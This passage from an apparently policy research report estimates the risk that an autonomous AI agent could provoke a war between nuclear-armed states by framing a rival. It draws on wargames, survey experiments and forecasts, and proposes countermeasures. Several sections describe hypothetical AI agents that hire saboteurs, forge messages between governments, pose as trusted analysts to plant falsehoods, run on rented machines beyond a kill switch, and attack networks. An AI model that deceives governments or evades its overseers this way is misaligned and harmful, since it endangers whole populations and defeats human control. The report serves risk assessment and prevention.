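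It would be very hard to do all of this at once. China is unlikely to share information about its networks with a country that is rushing forces towards Taiwan, and the United States would not want to open its own networks to a country that might have just attacked it. In most crises a government can begin with a moderate response and adjust it later, but here a mistaken first step could make the right response impossible.

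The choice does not require leaders to think that China is probably guilty. Let *p* be the probability that China is responsible, *K* the harm from cooperating with a guilty China, and *M* the harm from mobilising against an innocent one. Mobilising does less expected harm if *pK* > (1 − *p*)*M*, or

*p* > *M* / (*K* + *M*).

If mobilising needlessly would be as harmful as trusting a guilty China, mobilising makes sense once the probability that China is guilty exceeds 50%. If leaders think that trusting a guilty China would be three times as harmful, mobilising makes sense above 25%. An instigator might therefore succeed by making China a plausible suspect, even if it isn't the most likely one.

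Leaders can also wait, and the participants looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of military networks and essential services, isolating data centres the attackers might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and preventive action. An attacker who struck several times could therefore make it harder for leaders to wait.

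In the second turn, participants in all four runs considered international cooperation vital, including cooperation with China. This is mildly reassuring given Panda's fear that leaders who detect an AI agent will assume a rival government controls it. However, the organisers had told participants that the agents were acting without human control. That would be the hardest fact to establish in a real crisis, and the exercise did not test whether leaders would believe it.

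The participants also wanted to attack the agents. The options they considered ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. If the agents were running on servers in another country, that country might see the use of such a weapon as an attack on itself.

The exercise does not show how likely war would be. Smith and colleagues do not report how many participants favoured military action, and nobody played the Chinese government, so the participants never saw how it might have reacted. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. RAND made small changes to the scenario and the possible responses between runs, and in one run only one of the 12 participants had worked in government. The agents in the scenario were not trying to frame anyone and planted no clues, but participants still suspected China. This suggests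 that an instigator might not need to forge much evidence in a dispute that is already tense.

### Retaliation when the attacker is uncertain

Survey experiments measure people's choices more precisely, but the participants are seldom leaders. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) asked 735 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point how the United States should respond to an attack on its forces in Somalia. In every version, the casualties were four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The researchers randomly varied whether the attack was a cyberattack or an armed attack, and whether the attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor.

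About 41% of cadets chose to escalate after a cyberattack, compared with 5% after an armed attack. This difference is partly due to how escalation was measured. Sukin and Hedgecock counted any move from a cyberattack to physical force as escalation, even if the target was a small insurgent group, while a cadet who read about an armed attack by Iran's army had no higher step to choose. They acknowledge this problem and show that it does not explain the whole result. After a cyberattack by the group that Iran sponsored, 54% of cadets escalated, while random answers would have produced 43%.

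The cadets' choice of target matters more for catalytic war. When the Iranian army was the attacker, 27% wanted a physical attack on Iran, but only 7% did when the attacker was a group that Iran sponsored. Yet 71% of the cadets who read the version with the sponsored group thought its ties to Iran were strong. Several said they wanted to punish the attack without starting a larger conflict.

Of the 245 cadets who read about an insurgent group with no stated links, 141 guessed that a state was supporting it, most often Iran (44), China (29) or Russia (20). But only 8% wanted to retaliate against the suspected state, while 72% preferred to retaliate against the group. An instigator who hired gunmen might therefore find it easy to make people suspect a rival government but much harder to make them attack it. However, the attack in the experiment was small and far from home, and cadets might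 respond differently to a massacre in an American city.

Certainty about who was responsible also affects public support for retaliation. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), 2,025 Americans chose between possible responses to hypothetical cyberattacks. They were less willing to retaliate when the government was less certain who was responsible. For example, according to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), intelligence sources might be 70% certain that China was responsible for one attack and 40% certain that the United Kingdom was responsible for another. Respondents gave allies more benefit of the doubt than rivals, so weak evidence may win more support for retaliation against a rival than against an ally.

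The victims of an attack may also feel more certain about who did it than the evidence justifies. In *Can you have it both ways?* (Pischedda, Cheon and Moller, 2024), 402 American adults read about a fictional bombing with hundreds of casualties, in which intelligence and media reports pointed to one terrorist group. When the group had not claimed responsibility, 51% of those told the bombing was in their own country confidently blamed the group, compared with 34% of those told it was in a foreign country, even though both sets of readers had the same evidence. The researchers think anger explains much of this gap, because it makes people feel certain and want someone to blame. The gap disappeared when the group claimed responsibility.

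This helps explain how A could rush towards war while its allies remained unconvinced. Sceptical allies might slow A down, but A's leaders might also dismiss their doubts as disloyal. The experiment measured whom people blamed, not whether they wanted to retaliate, and a fictional bombing causes far less anger than a real one.

In a catalytic crisis, B would deny responsibility, but studies disagree about how much a denial helps. In May 2022, Pischedda and Cheon had 854 Americans read about an explosion at a NATO base in Poland that supplied weapons to Ukraine. In the account, analysts thought Russia was probably responsible but had not ruled out an accident. Whether participants read that Russia had claimed or denied the attack made no significant difference to their support for an air strike on a Russian base in Ukraine or for war against Russian forces there.

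*Denying the Obvious* has a more hopeful result. Its participants, also Americans, read that Iran or Qatar had attacked American commercial ships in the Persian Gulf, and saw evidence of who was responsible. In the first of three experiments, a denial lowered support for escalation by nearly 15 points. One possible reason for the difference is that Russia was already fighting a war next to Poland and had threatened NATO over the weapons, so readers had little reason to believe its denial. If so, denials are least effective when the accused country is already at war nearby and making threats, which is the kind of crisis an instigator would choose.

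All of these participants were American, and their answers had no consequences for them. Pischedda and colleagues cite research in which foreign policy elites responded to experiments much as the public did, but real leaders also have secret intelligence, advisers and a way to contact the other side directly. The experiments are better evidence of the public pressure leaders would face than of what they would do.

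### Whether a cyberattack alone would be enough

A cyberattack would be the easiest kind of attack for an AI system, since it might need no human accomplices. But no state is known to have gone to war because of a cyberattack alone. In 2017 malicious software called NotPetya caused about $10 billion of damage around the world. The United States and Britain blamed Russia's military, and the main responses were sanctions and criminal charges. In 2022 Albania considered asking its NATO allies for help after a cyberattack that it blamed on Iran, but cut diplomatic relations with Iran instead. In 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas was using for a cyberattack, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

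Public opinion has also tended towards restraint. Politicians of both parties called for retaliation after it was discovered in 2020 that hackers had used software from the company SolarWinds to get into American government networks. But *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*, an article in The National Interest, reports survey evidence that the public was highly sceptical of retaliating. It also notes that Americans are quick to support retaliation after physical attacks, even hypothetical ones. The SolarWinds hack was mainly espionage and killed nobody, so the public's response to it is weak evidence of how people would react to a deadly cyberattack.

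Cyberattacks have usually done too little damage to justify a war. *Sovereign Agents* (CNAS, 2025) says they played a fairly modest role in Russia's invasion of Ukraine because sophisticated attacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of work. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) adds that attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations.

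Sulmeyer expects AI to make cyberattacks much more useful strategically, mainly by easing the shortage of experts. The attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents worked together for days, suggests this shortage is already less of an obstacle. An instigator would still have trouble predicting an attack's effects. An attack that did too little would lead to sanctions, while one that did too much might destroy computers the instigator needed.

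RAND's participants treated a cyberattack as a possible act of war, but the one they considered had killed 26 people. A cyberattack that killed nobody might also be severe enough to count as one if it disabled the systems that warn of a nuclear attack or carry orders to nuclear forces. The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy, said the United States might consider using nuclear weapons in response to even a non-nuclear attack on such systems. Those systems are among the best protected, however. A lesser cyberattack is more likely to worsen a crisis that another event has started than to start a war by itself.

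### What raises the danger

The hoax call to Pakistan's president shows how much an existing crisis can help an instigator. On an ordinary day his staff might have dismissed it. In a crisis, forces are already on alert, officials are tired, and each government is looking for signs that the other is about to attack. But governments also watch each other more closely during a crisis and talk to mediators more often, which can expose a deception sooner. Péczeli warns that many of the newer nuclear rivalries have no arrangements for reducing risks or ending a crisis, so their leaders may not discover a deception as quickly.

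Schelling argued that short warning time is most dangerous for a country that feels it cannot wait. Péczeli points to rivalries in which one side is much stronger, because the weaker side may fear losing its weapons in a first strike. Changes in military planning can also shorten the time available. India's slow mobilisation in 2002 frustrated its generals, and the army later worked on plans to attack within days. Such plans may deter Pakistan from supporting militants, but they would leave mediators less time to discover that Pakistan was not responsible for an attack.

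Alliance commitments can draw many countries into a war over one country's mistake. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, near the border with Ukraine. Early reports blamed Russia, which was bombarding Ukraine that day, and an attack on Poland could have obliged all of NATO to respond. Within about a day, Poland and NATO said that a Ukrainian air-defence missile had probably gone astray. The alliance had good radar data and no need to retaliate immediately, and its larger members had strong reasons to avoid a war with Russia. Allies can therefore restrain a frightened government as well as join its war. The danger is greater if an ally has promised an automatic response, or if its leaders think that hesitation would destroy trust in their other promises.

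A story that leaders already believe may matter more than any of these conditions. *Fear over facts* (Dor, Shandler and colleagues, 2024) surveyed people just before and after a cyberattack on an Israeli hospital, and found that they interpreted the attack to fit what they already believed. Leaders have better information, but Nasser kept to his plan even after his own chief of staff found no Israeli build-up.

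Some governments have a policy of blaming terrorist attacks on the states that back the attackers. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration said it would hold states responsible for terrorists they supported or sheltered. India's government announced in May 2025 that it would treat any future terrorist attack as an act of war. These policies are meant to discourage states from hiding behind armed groups, and they may well do so. But they also lower the standard of proof, because a government no longer has to establish that its rival ordered the attack. That makes it easier for a third party to start a war by disguising its attack as the work of the rival's usual proxies.

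India and Pakistan come closest to combining an existing dispute, short warning times and leaders who expect the worst. Militants have repeatedly attacked India, in at least one case with well-documented direction from Pakistani soil, yet the two governments have stopped short of full-scale war. An AI instigator would have to use a false story to provoke a war that real attacks by enemies have so far failed to provoke.

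## Estimating the risk and lowering it

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how likely all four conditions are to hold at once. The closest work is models of nuclear war in general and surveys of experts, which give some idea of how uncertain any estimate must be.

### Models and forecasts of nuclear war

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, describe 14 ways a nuclear war could begin and group them into two branches. In the first branch, a government knows it is not under nuclear attack but feels threatened enough to strike first. In the second, it wrongly believes that another state has already attacked it with nuclear weapons, and launches what it thinks is retaliation. The annual rate of nuclear war is then

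λ_T × P_T + λ_F × P_F,

where λ_T is the yearly rate of serious threats, λ_F is the yearly rate of false beliefs, and each *P* is the chance that one such event leads to a nuclear strike.

One scenario in the second branch is close to catalytic war. A terrorist group explodes a nuclear bomb, and the attacked state blames a government. Baum and colleagues, drawing on Ayson, give three possible reasons for this. The attacked state may think the government acted alone, helped the terrorists, or should have stopped them. The last reason could also apply to AI agents, because A might hold B responsible merely for failing to shut down an agent in one of B's data centres.

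The model does not fit scenarios with an AI instigator well. Most such scenarios involve no nuclear explosion, so they would begin in the first branch as an ordinary crisis. The model's false alarms come from military exercises, harmless events such as a research rocket, human error and technical faults. It has no category for deliberately planted false alarms, although Baum and colleagues say the model is easy to extend.

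They decline to put numbers into it, because that would take "considerable guesswork". They describe an earlier model by Martin Hellman that illustrates the problem. Hellman estimated that events capable of setting off a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis happen at a rate of 0.06 a year, and that a third of them do set one off. He could only suggest a range of 0.1 to 0.5 each for the chance that the crisis leads to nuclear use and the chance that nuclear use leads to full-scale war. Multiplying these estimates gives a risk of full-scale war between 0.02% and 0.5% a year, a 25-fold range.

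Years without an attack do little to narrow such ranges. Baum and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of 0.034 nuclear terrorist attacks a year. If events occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in *t* years is e^(−λt), so even if that estimate was right, the chance of no attack in the next 20 years was 51%.

Forecasters have been more willing to give figures. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people in one or more incidents before 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

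None of the survey's published questions is about an AI instigating a war, but one covers part of how such a plot could work. It asked for the probability of an inadvertent nuclear detonation by 2030, in which a government wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. The median estimate was 1.3% for experts and 0.1% for superforecasters, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ran from 0.1% to 10%. These estimates cover ordinary errors as well as deception, so the probability of a detonation caused by a plot, with or without an AI, must be smaller.

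The survey also asked how forecasts would change if India suffered a terrorist attack and blamed Pakistan. The median answer was no change. This fits the record of crises that stopped short of full-scale war, but it is less reassuring than it sounds because participants may have already expected such an attack and included it in their forecasts. They also answered before the fighting of May 2025.

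An earlier project also left out third parties. Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, asked forecasters about AI in nuclear command systems and about tensions between the United States and China. The forecasters put the chance of an air or sea incident between the two countries' forces before 2028 at 19%, but they were not asked who might provoke one. All these forecasts predate the break-ins by AI models in 2026.

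### A worked example

The four conditions can still be combined into an estimate, provided that nobody mistakes the inputs for evidence. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that an AI system has both the motive and the independence to try, a 0.5 chance that people then give it the help it needs, a 0.3 chance that the disguise lasts until leaders decide, and a 0.1 chance that they go to war. All four numbers are illustrations. The chance that one attempt leads to war is

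0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.003,

or three in 1,000. If each input were three times too high, the answer would be 81 times too high.

A system that fails might try again. It has the motive for all its attempts or for none, so the 0.2 chance that it has the motive should be counted only once. If it does, each attempt has a 0.015 chance of causing a war. The chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts causes one is 1 − 0.985²⁰, or about 0.26. Multiplying by 0.2 gives an overall chance of about 0.05.

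Real attempts would not be independent. A plot that investigators uncover warns governments, police forces and AI companies, which makes the next one harder. If each failure halved the next attempt's chance of success, the total for 20 attempts would fall from 0.05 to about 0.006.

Greater capability has the opposite effect, because it raises several of the numbers together. Suppose the system is equally likely to be weak or strong. A weak system has a 0.05 chance of having both motive and independence, a 0.2 chance of getting help and a 0.1 chance of successful disguise. For a strong system, these chances are 0.35, 0.8 and 0.5. The averages are the same as before, but the chance of war from a single attempt rises from 0.003 to 0.007, and the strong system accounts for almost all of it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) makes a similar point using a standard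 formula, in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence. AI may increase all three at once, and poor oversight of a powerful system is a vulnerability that can create a threat.

Estimates made in 2026 could therefore soon be outdated. A clumsy system would probably be caught early, which would make later attempts harder. But a much more capable system might succeed before anyone knew to look for it.

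### Crisis, war, nuclear use and extinction

A single figure for "the risk" can combine very different outcomes. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) treats keeping a conventional war from becoming nuclear and keeping a limited nuclear war from becoming all-out as separate tasks. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute likewise asked separate questions about nuclear use that kills more than 1,000 people, about nuclear catastrophe and about extinction.

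The table extends the worked example in the same way with two more invented numbers, a 0.1 chance that the war becomes nuclear and a 0.3 chance that nuclear use then kills at least 10 million people.

| Outcome | One attempt | At least once in 20 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis in which leaders believe the false story | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| War | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear use | 0.0003 | 0.006 |
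| At least 10 million deaths | 0.00009 | 0.002 |

Extinction would be less likely still, since RAND found no plausible way for AI to cause it through nuclear war alone.

If the 20 attempts took place before 2045, the last line would make up about 4% of the total risk that the median expert gave Williams and colleagues, or 18% of the median superforecaster's. The invented figures are therefore compatible with the forecasts, but they could still be wrong. Going by the first line, crises would be about ten times as common as wars. Governments would then probably have some warning before the worst happened, but only if they investigated false alarms thoroughly enough to find out who caused them.

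### Choosing where to intervene

Halving any one of the four numbers halves the risk from a single attempt, but the numbers no longer matter equally if the system can keep trying. With 200 independent attempts, the chance of war in the example is 0.19. Halving the chance that the disguise holds reduces this only to 0.16, because repeated attempts make up for most of the lower success rate. Halving the chance of a motivated and independent system reduces it to 0.095. Preventing such systems from operating, or stopping them after their first attempt, is therefore worth more than the single-attempt calculation suggests.

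### Limits on agents without owners

There appears to be no general register of AI agents in 2026, and only scattered rules would stop an agent without an owner from renting computers. Banks have to identify their customers, and under international standards cryptocurrency exchanges have been expected to do the same since 2019. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. Companies' own controls are often weak. In a survey of firms that already use AI, only one in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents (cited in Jackson, 2026, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*).

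The break-ins of 2026 led to more drastic proposals. According to Biddle, these included a bill to require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems and a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to halt AI development. A kill switch could stop a system that runs on its developer's computers, but it would be much less useful against an agent that runs a published model on rented machines, which the developer doesn't control.

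Checks on payments and accounts might do more. Mythos 5 failed to pay for a phone number, and the cloud account used against Hugging Face was lost. These are only two cases, but they suggest that such obstacles can slow an agent. A person could open accounts for an agent, but the police could question that person.

Identity checks mainly burden honest users, including small companies, and they exclude people who lack documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous. A sudden ban could give agents like Panda's a motive to provoke a crisis. It would be safer to make a person legally responsible for each agent before such agents become common than to track them down later.

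### Investigating paid sabotage

European police forces and intelligence services already investigate the kind of low-paid attackers an AI instigator might hire. Prosecutors from several countries can form joint teams that share evidence directly. In 2025, German security agencies warned the public about recruiters looking for "disposable agents" online. Whoever is paying the attackers is harder to find, since a payment of a few hundred euros hardly stands out among ordinary transfers.

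Public warnings are probably the cheapest measure. In the earlier example of a recruiter whom 99 people refuse, a campaign that raised each person's chance of telling the police from 1% to 3% would raise the chance of at least one report from 63% to 95%. Nobody seems to have measured whether campaigns have such an effect. Campaigns also produce false reports, some of which will be about innocent foreigners.

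Hiring platforms such as RentAHuman could help by verifying who is behind each job. Verification would make the platforms slower and more expensive, and recruiters could move to private messaging. But all these measures also work against human instigators, so governments have reason to pay for them even if no AI system ever plots a war.

### Faster attribution of attacks by AI

When an AI agent attacks a government's computers, its developer may be the only one who can quickly find out what it was doing. To be useful in a crisis, the developer would have to share its findings within days at most, far sooner than Australia learned of the breach by an OpenAI agent.

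Developers could agree to search their records within a day of a government reporting a serious attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a summary of a February roundtable with more than 60 specialists, suggests permanent channels for governments, AI companies, national laboratories and military operators to report incidents and brief one another. Participants thought policymakers and developers didn't understand each other's work well enough. A company that first meets the relevant officials during a crisis will probably be slow to persuade them.

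Such searches would require companies to keep detailed records of what customers do, which threatens privacy and gives thieves something valuable to steal. A rival government might also distrust an American company that clears an American agency. An independent body that both countries trusted could check the records, but it would need access to some of the companies' most sensitive data.

Baum and colleagues note that investigators usually identify the perpetrators and any state sponsors of large terrorist attacks, but that it is less clear whether they can do so before leaders act. The same is probably true of attacks by AI if a developer holds the records.

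### Messages that leaders can trust

One of Panda's scenarios involves forged messages from one government to another during a crisis. Armed forces already authenticate important orders with codes, and governments encrypt their most sensitive communications. Political leaders are easier to reach with a fake message, as the hoax call to Pakistan's president in 2008 showed. Requiring officials to return any threatening call through a number they already have would add little burden beyond a few minutes' delay.

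Public images are harder to protect. Several camera makers and software companies support a common standard for attaching a signed record of where an image came from and how it has been edited. This can help verify an official video, but most genuine footage of an attack comes from bystanders, whose phones may not sign it. If officials distrusted all unsigned footage, they might dismiss the evidence that would clear B.

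A signature also proves only who sent a message. Panda imagines an AI agent that poses as an independent analyst and builds a reputation for accuracy before publishing a falsehood. Authentication would confirm that the false report came from the usual account. Intelligence services would need to know how the analyst obtained the information, or find a second source that did not depend on the first.

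### Hotlines

Washington and Moscow have had a direct line since 1963. The heads of military operations in India and Pakistan also have one, which they used to agree to the ceasefire in May 2025. But a hotline doesn't help if the other side won't answer. China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

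The most popular of the six general policies in Williams and colleagues' survey was a secure network that would connect the leaders of all nuclear-armed states and withstand cyberattacks and physical damage. The median expert thought it would reduce the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 25%, and the median superforecaster thought 15%. Participants who expected less from it pointed out that governments might ignore the network or use it to spread false information. The median expert gave it a 15% chance of being built within a few years, and the median superforecaster gave it 10%. A proposed version called CATALINK was still a concept when the Federation of American Scientists mentioned it in March 2026.

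The survey also allows a rough estimate of the cost per life saved. Respondents estimated what would happen if a non-profit organisation received $500 million to get the network adopted. With that money, the median expert's estimate of the chance of adoption rose by ten percentage points. The same group thought the network would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.85 percentage points. A tenth of that reduction, applied to 10 million deaths, is 8,500 expected lives, or about $59,000 for each life saved. The superforecasters' medians give 800 lives, at about $625,000 each. Multiplying medians is crude, and the figures leave out the cost of running the network. But American regulators routinely accept spending more than $10 million to prevent one death, so the policy looks like good value even on the superforecasters' figures.

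These benefits cover every cause of nuclear war. Against an AI instigator, a hotline would help most when A suspects a trick and wants to hear B's explanation, and least when A is already sure that B is lying.

### Joint inquiry

Rivals have occasionally investigated an attack together. In October 1904 a Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, apparently believing that Japanese torpedo boats were among them. Many people in Britain wanted war. The two governments instead referred the case to a commission of admirals from five countries, which reported four months later that there had been no torpedo boats. Russia paid compensation and the crisis passed. The inquiry probably helped more by giving both governments an honourable reason to wait than by what it found.

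Later experience between India and Pakistan is less encouraging. After militants attacked an Indian air base at Pathankot in January 2016, India allowed Pakistani investigators to visit. Cooperation soon broke down, and Indian investigators never made the return visit they had expected. In 2025, Pakistan offered to take part in a neutral investigation of the Pahalgam massacre, but India did not accept.

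India's reluctance is understandable. A guilty government can use an inquiry to delay punishment or learn what the other side knows, and visiting investigators may see military secrets. An innocent government that has just come under suspicion has no quick way to prove that its offer of an inquiry is sincere. Rivals could reduce these problems by agreeing in advance on a small neutral team, the evidence it may examine and a deadline. As of 2026, no nuclear-armed rivals appear to have such an agreement.

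### More time to decide

A longer delay before retaliation would make most of the other measures more effective, because investigators, hotline calls and inquiries all need time. One participant in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable argued that slow responses can help calm a nuclear crisis, since diplomacy through human channels imposes restraint. The roundtable's summary recommends that the United States avoid AI systems that automatically shorten deliberation, and notes that the Pentagon's push to adopt AI quickly conflicts with this advice.

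International agreement has concentrated on the narrower problem of keeping humans involved in nuclear decisions. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports that this has been a key subject of talks between states. But keeping humans involved doesn't give them more time to decide. SIPRI warns that fear of falling behind in AI could even push a state to adopt launch on warning, a policy of firing its missiles before an apparent attack has landed.

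Governments could also review their own procedures for ways they might wrongly believe they were under attack. The United States announced such a review in 2022. In a survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert estimated that reviews by every nuclear-armed state would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20%, while the median superforecaster estimated 10%. Sceptics in the survey said that reviews mostly address accidents, which they considered a small part of the risk. Reviewers could partly answer this objection by testing how their systems handle deliberately planted evidence.

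Requiring a second person to approve an American president's order to launch nuclear weapons is more controversial. The median expert thought it would reduce the risk by 10%, and the median superforecaster thought 3%. But 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters thought it would increase the risk, because slower decisions might weaken deterrence. Baum and colleagues describe the same trade-off for forces on high alert, which may discourage a real attack but make a mistaken launch more likely.

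Forces that could survive a first strike would also let leaders wait, as Schelling argued. Submarines are the usual choice, but they are expensive, and ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* raises the possibility that future AI could help find them. Most participants in Williams and colleagues' survey did not think more detectable submarines would raise the risk of catastrophe. For neighbours such as India and Pakistan, mobile missiles are a cheaper way to protect a nuclear force, but moving them during a crisis can look like preparation for an attack. Both countries would be safer if they agreed in peacetime which movements to announce.
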